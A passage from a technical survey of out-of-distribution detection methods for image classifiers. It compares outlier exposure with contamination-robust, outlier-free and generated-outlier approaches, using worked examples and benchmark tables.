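With $\pi = 0.1$ and $A_{\text{in}}$ held at 95%, a detector that accepts 40% of OOD images accepts 89.5% of the mixture, and one that accepts 10% of OOD images accepts 86.5%. Since $A_{\text{in}}$ cannot fall further, the total can fall only if the detector rejects more OOD images. This does not require knowing $\pi$, but its size still matters. With $\pi = 0.01$, the same improvement lowers the total by only 0.3 points, and 10,000 images from the mixture would include only about 100 OOD images to learn from.

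Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared methods on the same labelled data and the same mixture, of which 10% was OOD. WOODS's FPR95 was 7.36 points lower than OE's, and its strongest results were on textures and Places365. The researchers also confirmed that the trained networks satisfied the constraints.

The weak point is the assumption that the labelled images represent the ID part of the mixture. Suppose someone trains a leaf classifier on photographs from one camera, and the mixture comes from users' phones. A detector that rejects every phone picture satisfies both constraints, which apply only to the labelled images. It also achieves the best possible value of the objective, because it accepts nothing from the mixture, so training would favour this detector even though it is useless on phone pictures.

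Shah included WOODS in the comparison on apple leaves and considers its assumption the most realistic of any method there. Shah built the mixture from held-out plant images and ImageNet-O photographs, which tests whether WOODS can handle missing labels but not a change of camera. The semantically coherent benchmark is a harder and more realistic test in this respect, because its unlabelled cats come from a different dataset than the labelled ones.

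### Filtering by gradients

In 2024, Du, Fang and colleagues proposed SAL ("separate and learn") in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. The method goes back to selecting individual images, with a mathematical guarantee about the selection. They train a classifier on the labelled images and compute the average gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which those images would still change the weights. For each unlabelled image, they compute the gradient using the classifier's own prediction as the label, then subtract the average gradient.

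They then find the direction along which these differences are largest and score each image by the square of its component in that direction. They set a cutoff that most labelled images fall below and treat images that score above it as candidate outliers. In a second round of training, a detector learns to separate these candidates from the labelled images.

Their theorem bounds how many OOD images the filter misses and how many ID images it wrongly selects. The guarantee requires large samples, a classifier that fits the ID data well, and a large enough difference between the gradients of the ID data and those of the mixture. The third condition is harder to check than the first two because it depends on OOD images that nobody has identified.

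Outliers that the classifier labels with high confidence are likely to escape because their gradients are small. With the predicted class as the label, the derivative of the classification loss with respect to that class's logit is the predicted probability minus one. This is −0.6 for an image labeled "ship" with 40% confidence, but only −0.01 at 99% confidence. A house number confidently labeled "ship" therefore looks like a well-learned ID image, even though OOD detection is meant to catch such overconfident mistakes. The theorem does not contradict this, because its condition on the gradients may not hold in such a case.

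### How contamination affects OE in practice

Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, varied the contamination directly. They split CIFAR-10's training images in half, used one half as labelled ID data and mixed images from the other into outliers from CIFAR-100. The auxiliary set always had 50,000 images, of which 0, 5, 10, 30 or 50% were ID.

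They compared OE and WOODS with their own method, MVOL, which changes the targets for the auxiliary images. They argue that outliers contain weak traces of ID classes, such as car headlights that resemble a cat's eyes, and that OE is wrong to suppress these as noise. MVOL uses the network's current class probabilities as targets, but caps each at a small value $\epsilon$.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the network gives an auxiliary image a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The target for "ship" is 0.05 and the other targets stay at 0.01, so the targets sum to 0.14. The derivative of the loss with respect to the "ship" logit is 0.91 × 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.077, compared with 0.81 under OE. MVOL still lowers the network's confidence, but with a derivative about a tenth as large.

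If the image shows a ship, the weaker push does less damage. But the network gives the same probabilities to a house number that it misclassifies as a ship, and the weaker push then corrects that error less. MVOL cannot distinguish these cases, so its advantage must come from the reduced damage outweighing the weaker correction.

Without auxiliary images, the classifier had an AUROC of 89.8% and an accuracy of 91.4%. These are the results with auxiliary images, averaged over five runs and, for AUROC, over six test sets. Here Lei and colleagues scored images by the largest logit for both OE and MVOL.

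| ID share of the auxiliary set | OE, AUROC | MVOL, AUROC | WOODS, AUROC | OE, accuracy | MVOL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 90.2% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Outlier exposure (OE) got steadily worse as more in-distribution (ID) images contaminated the outlier set. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 18.0% of out-of-distribution images with a clean outlier set, 22.1% with 5% contamination and 37.7% with 30%. Over the same range, MVOL's rate rose from 17.3% to 20.7%, and WOODS's stayed at about 22%. When half the auxiliary images were ID, OE's rate was 19.6 percentage points higher than MVOL's. OE's AUROC was then barely better than with no auxiliary images,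 and its accuracy was more than three points lower.

With no contamination, OE had the highest AUROC and accuracy of the three methods, and at 5% contamination its FPR95 equaled that of WOODS. If the increase in FPR95 is roughly proportional to contamination, a level of 1%, as in Tiny Images, would raise OE's FPR95 by less than one point. Methods for contaminated data are therefore hardly worth their complexity for an outlier set that clean.

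Even the 0% row is slightly contaminated, because 2% of CIFAR-100's training images show pickup trucks or buses, which resemble CIFAR-10 classes. The number of genuine outliers also falls from 50,000 to 25,000 as contamination rises. This probably explains little of the decline in performance, because the number of images mattered little in earlier experiments with varied outliers.

The decline is larger than the theory of the ideal classifier suggests. The added images were a random half of CIFAR-10, so they closely resembled the ID data, and for an ideal classifier this kind of contamination changes neither the ranking by $p(i\mid x)$ nor the predicted classes. A real network is trained on a limited number of images, so it can learn to treat particular cats as outliers and then generalize this to new cats in the test set.

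Lei and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the averaged outputs of several others, a technique called ensemble distillation. Without auxiliary images, such a network accepted 40.6% of OOD images. With 30% contamination, OE raised this to 51.2%, while MVOL lowered it to 13.8%. WOODS accepted about 51–52% at every contamination level for which results can be compared, so its robustness in the main experiment evidently depends on the kind of training as well as on the constraints.

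### Are equal probabilities the right target?

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also object to giving every outlier the same target, even when the outlier set is clean. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and assigning equal probabilities to all classes discards this information. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), divides the network's logits by a temperature $T$ and uses the resulting softer probabilities as the target.

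For three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the network's top probability is 93.6%. The target for that class is 73.6% with $T=2$ and 41.5% with $T=10$. As $T$ grows, the target approaches 33.3%, the value used in OE. AOE learns a $T$ between 1 and 10 during training. One loss pushes the softened probabilities towards equality, and another pushes the network's output towards the softened probabilities. The detector does not use $T$ at test time.

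Wan and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the difference between the average MSP on ID images and on OOD images:

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - g - \frac{g(1-g)}{2}\,\nu_o^2 + R, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_o}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ are the average gaps between the two largest logits on ID and OOD images, $\nu_o^2$ is the variance of that gap on OOD images, and $R$ collects the remaining terms. They interpret the bound to mean that $\mu_o$ should not be made too small.

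The formula does not support this interpretation. With ten classes and a variance of 1, the two terms for OOD images subtract 0.321 when $\mu_o = 1$, but only 0.145 when $\mu_o = 0$. If nothing else changes, the bound is more favourable when the outliers' logits are equal, which is the goal of OE. Equal targets may still harm the network by changing its features for ID images, but the theorem does not cover that effect, so the case for AOE rests on its experiments.

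Those follow the OpenOOD protocol. FPR95 is again the share of OOD images accepted, and the AOE figures are for the version that learns $T$ and the network's weights together:

| ID data | Near OOD, OE | Near OOD, AOE | Far OOD, OE | Far OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

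The abstract gives slightly larger gains for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. For each dataset, it pairs the near-OOD result of one version of AOE with the far-OOD result of the other, so no single version achieves both gains.

The largest gain, 8.7 points on far OOD for CIFAR-100, comes from a ResNet-18. With a Wide ResNet, AOE lowered the share of outliers accepted only from OE's 36.3% to 35.0%. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft targets, which contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. These lowered the ResNet-18's figure from 54.8% to 50.2%, more than half of AOE's gain. The results vary by several points between runs, so the exact share is uncertain, but similarity between classes is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

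Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE depends on outliers that partly resemble the ID classes. When an outlier is far from all of these classes, the network may already assign them nearly equal probabilities, and softening those probabilities produces almost the same target as OE. This would probably happen with random photographs and an apple-leaf classifier, unless the classifier started out overconfident about the photographs.

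AOE might also tolerate contamination, since its target for a truck in the outlier set would still have "truck" as the most likely class. Wan and colleagues did not test this. They found that AOE still outperformed OE when they used 300K Random Images as the outlier set, and also when they randomly discarded some of the outliers. More outliers did not always improve the results.

### When outliers are scarce

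Some tasks have few suitable outliers to sort. A few hundred random photographs were enough for Liznerski and colleagues' one-class task, but text is a harder test of small outlier sets because nearly all of it shares the same words and grammar.

*AP-OOD* describes a detector for language models that works with any number of outliers, including none. Its main experiment uses a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, and earlier detectors averaged these vectors over the whole text. Averaging can hide an anomaly because different sets of vectors can have the same average, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). AP-OOD instead learns which parts of a text to weight most heavily, and measures a squared distance $d^2$ between the result and the same quantity for the ID texts.

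When outliers are available, the detector treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is ID. Each outlier adds $-\log(1-e^{-d^2})$ to the loss, before weighting. This term is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 but only 0.05 at a squared distance of 3, so training concentrates on outliers to which the detector still assigns a high probability of being ID.

The ID data were 100,000 articles, and the outliers came from C4, a large collection of web text. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID texts, the detector accepted an average of 4.7% of OOD texts without outliers and 0.1% with 10,000 outliers. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the hardest OOD texts, the rate fell from 12.9% to less than 0.1%. Most of the methods tested detected Reddit posts and summaries of casual dialogues almost perfectly with as few as eight outliers.

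More outliers did not help with every kind of text. For a model that translates English into French, 100,000 outliers from the web lowered the average share of OOD texts accepted from 75.3% to 49.4%. But the share rose from 89.2% to 95.9% for legal texts and from 61.6% to 79.8% for medical texts. *AP-OOD* warns that outliers unlike the texts encountered in use can put the boundary in the wrong place. These results suggest that this happened here, even though the set was large.

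### What still needs checking by hand

A method that needs no clean outliers for training may still need them to choose its settings. For example, the version of AP-OOD that trains without outliers has two settings that its creators chose using the auxiliary set. For each task, they tried five values of one and four of the other, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC on held-out texts from that set. Someone with no outliers would have had to guess these values. On the news task, with the other settings fixed, the average FPR95 ranged from 4.0% to 25.4% across the five values of the first setting.

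The two cutoffs of Peng, Wang and colleagues have the same problem. Of the 27 combinations they report for CIFAR-10, the best had an FPR95 of 13.1% and the worst 87.4%. Their main result uses the best combination, though this is unlikely to have inflated the result much, because two neighbouring combinations gave 13.6% and 13.7%. Still, a user who started from a bad combination would do far worse than with an ordinary classifier, and would need some labelled OOD images to notice.

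A validation set can be contaminated and still be useful, though. Suppose a share $e$ of its supposed outliers are in fact ID and resemble the other ID images. A detector cannot separate those from the ID data, so they contribute an AUROC of 50%, and the measured value is

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-e)\times\text{true AUROC} + e\times 50\%$$

With $e = 0.2$, detectors with true AUROCs of 95% and 90% have measured AUROCs of 86% and 82%, so the better detector still scores higher. Choosing settings this way doesn't require clean outliers, but it does require enough images to detect the smaller difference between the measured AUROCs.

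The formula fails in the same situation as WOODS. If the ID images in the mixture come from a different camera than the labelled ones, rejecting them raises a detector's measured AUROC above its true value. More unlabelled data cannot reveal the mistake, because only labels would show that the rejected images are ordinary leaves or cats.

Someone therefore has to label some images from where the detector will be used. This takes much less effort than cleaning an outlier set. Checking 1,000 validation images at five seconds each takes about 83 minutes.

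## Detectors trained without outlier images

OE uses a collection of real images to teach a detector what lies outside the ID data. Without such a collection, some methods get this information from an ordinary trained classifier. Others build an assumption into the training, for example that a photograph turned on its side is unfamiliar, or make artificial outliers from the ID data. The withdrawal of Tiny Images affected none of these methods, so their results should be easier to reproduce than those of OE. OE still detects most unfamiliar images better than they do on CIFAR-10, but its lead shrinks or disappears on some other benchmarks.

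### Scores from an ordinary classifier

A post-hoc score is a familiarity score that researchers compute from a finished classifier without retraining it. The MSP is the simplest. The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the same logits, and their fine-tuning with outliers is optional. The two scores are closely related:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$$

For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the right-hand side is 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, which is the logarithm of 93.6%. A familiar image tends to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel in the MSP. Using the energy alone avoids this cancellation. Ordinary training often gives familiar images a low energy, but it does not directly optimize for this or guarantee it, because a network can change an image's energy without changing its classification loss.

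Other scores use the features, the list of numbers $h(x)$ from which the last layer computes the logits. In 2022, Sun, Ming and colleagues proposed measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They scale every feature vector to length one and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$s(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)}\rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

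The method usually called KNN scores an image by the distance from its features to those of the $k$-th nearest training image. If the three training images nearest to an unfamiliar photograph are at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the photograph looks familiar with $k=1$ because of a single odd training image, but with $k=3$ its distance is 0.9. KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the ID data, but it needs the training features at test time. These take up about 26 megabytes for 50,000 CIFAR images with 128 features each.

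ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues published in 2023, changes an image's features before scoring them. It sets a fixed percentage of the activations to zero, starting with the smallest. If the activations are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, removing the lowest 60% leaves only 4 and 3. One version keeps these values unchanged. Another divides the original total of 10 equally between them, so each becomes 5. A third multiplies them by $e^{10/7}$, or about 4.2, where 10 and 7 are the totals before and after pruning. The network then computes the logits and the energy as usual. ASH is based on the idea that large networks produce more detail than classification needs, and that this surplus makes unfamiliar images harder to recognise.

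### Changing the training

Enlarging a classifier's logits can lower its training loss without changing its predictions. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is 0.066, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.003. Training therefore tends to keep enlarging the logits after the network has learned to classify the training images. The larger weights that produce these logits also act on unfamiliar images, which probably contributes to overconfidence.

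Logit normalisation (LogitNorm), which Wei, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their overall length during training:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x)\rVert)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x)\rVert)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. The logit vector (5, 2, 1) has a length of about 5.48. With $\tau = 0.5$, the top class gets a probability of 63.8%, and doubling the logits leaves it at 63.8%. The network can reduce the loss only by changing the logits relative to each other.

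Normalisation also limits the confidence the network can reach in training. With three classes and $\tau = 0.5$, the correct class can get a probability of at most 85.3%. But with a small temperature such as 0.04, the limit is practically 100%, so it cannot be what restrains the network. LogitNorm must work mainly by making the size of the logits irrelevant to the loss.

CSI, which Tack, Mo and colleagues proposed in 2020, gets its extra information from altered copies of the ID images. It builds on contrastive training, in which a network compares two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image. For copies with outputs $z$ and $z'$, the loss is

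$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,z')/\tau}}{\sum_{v} e^{\cos(z,v)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over $z'$ and the outputs for the other images in the batch. The network learns to give the two copies similar outputs and different images different ones. CSI also turns each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the turned copies as different images. An additional output learns to name the rotation. To recognise an upside-down horse as different from an upright one, the network has to learn where the legs and head normally are.

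At test time, CSI finds the training image whose output vector is most similar to the test image's and multiplies that similarity by the length of the test image's vector. Both values tend to be higher for familiar images. The labelled version treats every combination of class and rotation as a separate class.

Rotation works well for horses but badly for textures or aerial photographs, which look normal in any orientation. Treating rotated copies of these images as different would teach the network to separate familiar images from each other. Users of CSI therefore have to know which changes make an image unfamiliar, even though the method needs no outlier images.

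Blur and noise raise the same question, but the answer depends on severity, since a slightly blurred cat is still a cat but a severely blurred one may be unrecognisable. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on each of the 75 combinations. They then trained a new network on the corrupted images, using the measured accuracy as the target for the true class. If the classifier was correct on 60% of CIFAR-100 images under some corruption, the target for those images was 0.6 for the true class and about 0.004 for each of the others. At an accuracy of 1%, the target is 0.01 for every class, the same as in OE.

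They corrupted one training image in five and chose the corruptions so that the targets covered the whole range evenly. The results below are for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images:

| Training | Accuracy | OOD images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 23.4% |
| Corrupted images keep their class labels | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Corrupted images as outliers in the OE loss | 76.6% | 85.1% |
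| Graded targets | 79.2% | 86.0% |

Treating every corrupted image as an outlier was enough to get nearly all of the improvement in detection, but it lowered accuracy. The graded targets mainly restored the lost accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found noisy ID images useless as outliers because the classifier memorised the noise. The two results are consistent because detection depended heavily on the kind of corruption. With graded targets, the network detected 37.2% of OOD images when the only corruption was Gaussian noise, and 77.9% when it was elastic distortion, which warps the shapes in a picture.

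### Artificial outliers among the features

Du, Wang and colleagues introduced VOS ("virtual outlier synthesis") in 2022. It generates outliers as feature vectors, which are easier to make than realistic images of unfamiliar things. During training, it treats the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and a spread shared by all classes. It then draws many random points from each distribution and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. An additional loss trains the network to assign high energy to these outliers and low energy to the features of ID images.

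The outliers lie only about 24% further from the centre than typical draws. With 128 features, a typical draw lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in 128 directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 draws, which is used as the outlier, lies about 14 away. Its direction is also random, and nothing ensures that real unfamiliar images lie in that direction.

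A second limitation is that the sampled points do not come from any image, so the loss on them can adjust only the layers after the features. The earlier layers, which determine the features of an unfamiliar photograph, are trained only on ID images.

The Gaussian assumption can fail too. Suppose a class consists of two groups of images, centred at −3 and 3 along some feature. A single Gaussian fitted to both peaks at zero, where there are no images, so VOS would never choose an outlier there. NPOS (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian with distances to neighbours. It picks the training features that are furthest from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, adds random noise to them, and keeps the noisy points that lie furthest from the training data. It can therefore generate outliers in the gap between the two groups.

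Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make artificial outliers by mixing the features of two ID images from different classes. Their method relies on neural collapse, which tends to occur when training continues after a network has already classified its training images correctly. The features of each class gather around a single point, and these points lie at equal distances from the overall centre and from each other. If $m$ is their distance from the centre, a mixture with shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ of two class centres lies at a distance $r$ given by

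$$r^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, an even mixture lies at 0.67$m$ and a mixture of 90% and 10% at 0.89$m$. Mixtures are therefore always closer to the centre than pure classes. Wang and colleagues expect images that fall between two known classes to behave similarly, which is why they aim the method at near OOD.

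They train the network to place the mixed features on inner shells around the centre, using an extra output that they discard afterwards. Another loss keeps the mixed features from pointing in the same direction as any class. Unlike the random points in VOS, the mixtures come from real ID images, so the loss can also adjust the earlier layers.

Two steps in the printed algorithm are hard to reconcile with this account. The algorithm rescales each mixed feature vector to length one, which discards the length that mixing reduced. It also chooses the target shell at random. The extra output therefore cannot predict the shell better than chance, and the loss on the distance pulls the features towards the average of the shells. The number of shells should then hardly matter, yet on CIFAR-100 the reported AUROC was about 1.3% lower with one shell than with four. The code that produced the results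 may differ from the printed algorithm. If so, anyone reimplementing BootOOD from the paper would have to work out the differences.

### A comparison with OE under one protocol

For their main experiments, Lei and colleagues trained all the networks themselves and tested them on the same images. They used a Wide ResNet, trained for 100 epochs and ran each method five times. OE took its outliers from 300K Random Images, and each training step used equal numbers of outlier and ID images. The post-hoc scores all used the same five ordinary classifiers. Lei and colleagues then repeated everything with ensemble distillation from ten networks ("distilled" below).

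The figures are the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance, averaged over six test sets that do not include the other CIFAR set:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.3% | 55.8% | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 41.2% | 38.2% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| ASH | 40.0% | 36.5% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| KNN | 30.9% | 42.0% | 82.0% | 84.7% |
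| Mahalanobis | 24.0% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 42.4% |
| VOS | 34.7% | 30.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| ATOL | 12.9% | 28.1% | 64.7% | 74.1% |
| OE | 4.3% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 47.0% |

ATOL's artificial outliers are images rather than features. On CIFAR-10 it came closest to OE, but it still accepted three times as many OOD images as OE, and more than twice as many after distillation. OE also had the highest AUROC of the methods in the table, at 98.6%. Its better detection did not reduce classification accuracy, which was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary classifier.

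VOS improved on the plain energy score by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. Results for both methods varied between runs by about five points on CIFAR-10 and about two on CIFAR-100, so five runs are weak evidence of a gain. VOS raised accuracy slightly on both datasets.

On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score matched OE without any outliers in training, and it did better than OE after distillation. But its AUROC was lower than OE's (87.4% compared with 89.8%), so OE was better on average across all cutoffs. The score also seems to depend heavily on the experimental setup. Wang and colleagues, using a ResNet-18 and other test sets, reported a CIFAR-100 AUROC of only 69.4% on far OOD and 59.2% on near OOD.

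KNN did well on CIFAR-10 but was slightly worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no method was best on every dataset in OpenOOD. A user without outliers therefore has to choose among many scores, and a good result on one dataset is a poor predictor of results on another.

The comparison favours OE in one respect, because its outliers come from the same source as the CIFAR images. OE's lead over outlier-free methods should therefore be smaller for in-distribution data without a matching collection of outliers.

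### Where OE loses its lead

Corrupted images had already beaten OE in some tests by early 2021. Techapanurak and colleagues trained OE with the full Tiny Images collection and averaged the results over eight OOD test sets. The table shows the share of OOD images detected at 95% ID acceptance by a DenseNet:

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary | Corrupted images | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of all eight | 51.6% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
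| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of all eight | 27.5% | 85.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.6% |

For CIFAR-100, training on corrupted images did much better on average than ordinary training, but it did worse in the near-OOD test against CIFAR-10.

Five of the eight test sets are cropped or shrunken scenes and ImageNet photographs, and the network trained on corrupted images detected at least 96% of the images in each. Tack and colleagues had noticed that resizing artefacts make the shrunken versions easy to detect. Training on pixelated and compressed images may have taught the network to spot such artefacts, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the cropped versions and SVHN gave similar results. Still, the experiment mostly shows that corrupted images help with far OOD.

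ImageNet-200 gives outlier-free methods a better chance, because its images are larger and OE does less well there. Wang and colleagues tested many methods on it under the OpenOOD protocol. For OE, the table uses the FPR95 that Wan and colleagues reported under the same protocol:

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| KNN | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| ASH | 64.9% | 27.3% |
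| LogitNorm | 57.1% | 26.2% |
| BootOOD | 53.2% | 33.1% |
| OE | 52.6% | 35.2% |

Wan and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted, which is not the OpenOOD convention. But the two papers give nearly the same near-OOD figure for OE on CIFAR-10 (19.7% and 19.8%), so they probably calculated the same quantity.

KNN, ASH and LogitNorm did best on far OOD, with error rates eight or nine points below OE's. On near OOD, OE was slightly ahead, but BootOOD came within a point of it and the plain MSP was only about two points behind. Training on outliers gave OE almost no advantage over the MSP on either near or far OOD. KNN, ASH and LogitNorm were worse than the MSP on near OOD, so none of them is a safe general replacement.

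Wang and colleagues claim that BootOOD beats every OpenOOD method, including OE, on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-100. But BootOOD's near-OOD FPR95 was 51.0%, while Wan and colleagues reported 30.7% for OE. Unless the two papers' experiments differ in some important way, the claim does not hold for this metric.

Wang and colleagues report only the average over the two near-OOD tests, so BootOOD may still be better on one of them. OE's outliers share a source with Tiny ImageNet but not with CIFAR-10, the other test. If OE made no errors on Tiny ImageNet and had an FPR95 of 61% on CIFAR-10, its average would be about 30.7%, and BootOOD could be better on CIFAR-10.

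The reported results also show signs of error. LogitNorm's CIFAR-10 classifier was only 59.6% accurate and VOS's ImageNet-200 classifier only 49.7%, so training must have gone wrong for both. BootOOD has a far-OOD FPR95 of exactly 33.13% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and NPOS has the same figure on CIFAR-10, which suggests a copying error. BootOOD's lead over other outlier-free methods therefore needs an independent check.

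On the full 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark, post-hoc scores have hardly any competition from OE. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen of them using a ResNet-50 and six OOD test sets. AUROC averaged 74.1% for the MSP, 79.8% for the energy and 86.0% for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. Its own score reached 89.9%. This score compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, splits the differences into two groups and combines them with the energy.

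The group a difference goes into depends on the sum of the classifier's weights for that feature over all classes. Adding the same number to each of these weights changes the sum but none of the class probabilities, so the split may reflect little of what the classifier has learned. Zou and colleagues improved on the best earlier score, CADRef, by only 0.7 points on average, and by 0.1 points without ImageNet-O.

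ImageNet-O strongly affects all these averages. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers are overconfident on its images, where the energy score had an AUROC of 41.8%, worse than chance, and the new score reached 71.8%. Over the other five test sets, the energy score's AUROC averaged 87.4% and the new score's 93.6%. An ordinary classifier's features therefore contain a good deal of information about unfamiliar images that its logits do not show.

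Zhang and colleagues improved detection without outliers in another way, by randomly altering the training images, as many researchers already do to raise accuracy. This helped in the standard tests and when the ID test images included changes of style or image quality. Every method they tried had difficulty in the second setting, so training without outliers does not by itself solve OE's problem with blurred trucks.

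### Outliers in tuning and pre-training

Researchers can train a detector without outlier images and still use them to choose its settings. KNN needs a value for $k$, ASH needs a share of activations to remove, and LogitNorm needs a temperature. Zhang and colleagues point out that test images were used to choose such settings for the original Mahalanobis detector and several other methods, as with ODIN.

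Even OpenOOD's separate validation images are real OOD images. For the ImageNet benchmarks, they are 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the test sets, although Zhang and colleagues made sure that the two sets' classes differ. Researchers use the validation images to choose a detector's settings and to decide which training checkpoint to keep, so someone with no OOD images might choose worse settings than the benchmark did.

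Papers sometimes disagree about which methods need outlier images. Zhang and colleagues list a 2020 extension of ODIN by Hsu, Shen and colleagues among the methods tuned on test samples, whereas Techapanurak and colleagues describe it as workable without OOD samples. In their own method, Techapanurak and colleagues avoided tuning on OOD samples by using accuracy on ID validation data to choose the share of corrupted images. This was reasonable because detection hardly changed over a wide range of shares.

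BootOOD shows how much a single choice can matter. Wang and colleagues computed five different scores from each trained network, with these near-OOD AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| ReAct | 87.0% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| Length of the feature vector | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
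| MSP | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |

The paper's main results use the best of five scores in each column. They write that they chose it with ID validation images only, but do not explain how. ID images alone cannot give an AUROC, and all five scores use the same classifier, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. They could have used mixed features as artificial outliers, but the paper does not mention this.

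Whether BootOOD works depends on the choice of score. Choosing the length of the feature vector based on the CIFAR-10 results would give a detector worse than chance on CIFAR-100. Using the MSP on every dataset would give BootOOD an AUROC of 89.2% on CIFAR-10, below the 90.7% that KNN reached with an ordinary classifier.

Pre-training can bring in far more outside images than tuning does. Techapanurak and colleagues note that OOD detection is easier with a network pre-trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues tested two pre-trained networks: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. They mark both as exceptions to their rule that classifiers train only on the ID training images.

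OpenOOD's ban on shared classes covers the outlier set but not the images used in pre-training. Suppose someone starts a CIFAR-10 classifier from a network trained on ImageNet and tests it on Tiny ImageNet. That network has already been trained to recognize the classes now treated as unfamiliar, using labels that OE would not have used. A detector built on it may be useful, but comparing it with OE trained from scratch would not show that outlier images are unnecessary.

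Pre-training does not guarantee good detection either. Shah's ordinary apple-leaf classifier also started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many cars, yet the classifier's MSP was no better than chance at separating leaves from cars.

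## Outliers generated by image models or described in words

A pre-trained model can also supply the outliers. Image generators can make outlier images, and models trained on captioned images can use words such as "violin" in place of images. Researchers then don't need to collect outlier images, but most of these methods depend on a model that someone else trained on a far larger collection of web data.

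### Generated outliers that look familiar

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 mostly makes pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, so some of the images meant as outliers look like horses or other in-distribution objects. Generated outlier sets can therefore be contaminated, as collected ones can. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, found that detection gets worse as the share of such pictures rises.

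Earlier methods tried to pick out the generated images that were truly unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues' method, ATOL, instead sets up an artificial detection task and links it to the real one:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Zheng and colleagues choose a small region of latent vectors for each class. Images made from that region become artificial ID images with that class's label.
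2. Images made from latent vectors outside these regions become artificial outliers.
3. An extra loss trains the generator so that latent vectors far apart give images that are far apart, which keeps the two groups of images from overlapping.
4. The classifier learns the labels of the real and artificial ID images, and the OE loss pushes it towards equal probabilities on the artificial outliers. Another loss pulls the features of each artificial ID image towards those of real images with the same label.

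If the classifier produces matching features for the artificial and real ID images, and it separates the artificial ID images from the artificial outliers, it must also separate the real ID images from those outliers. This holds even if an artificial outlier looks like a horse to a person.

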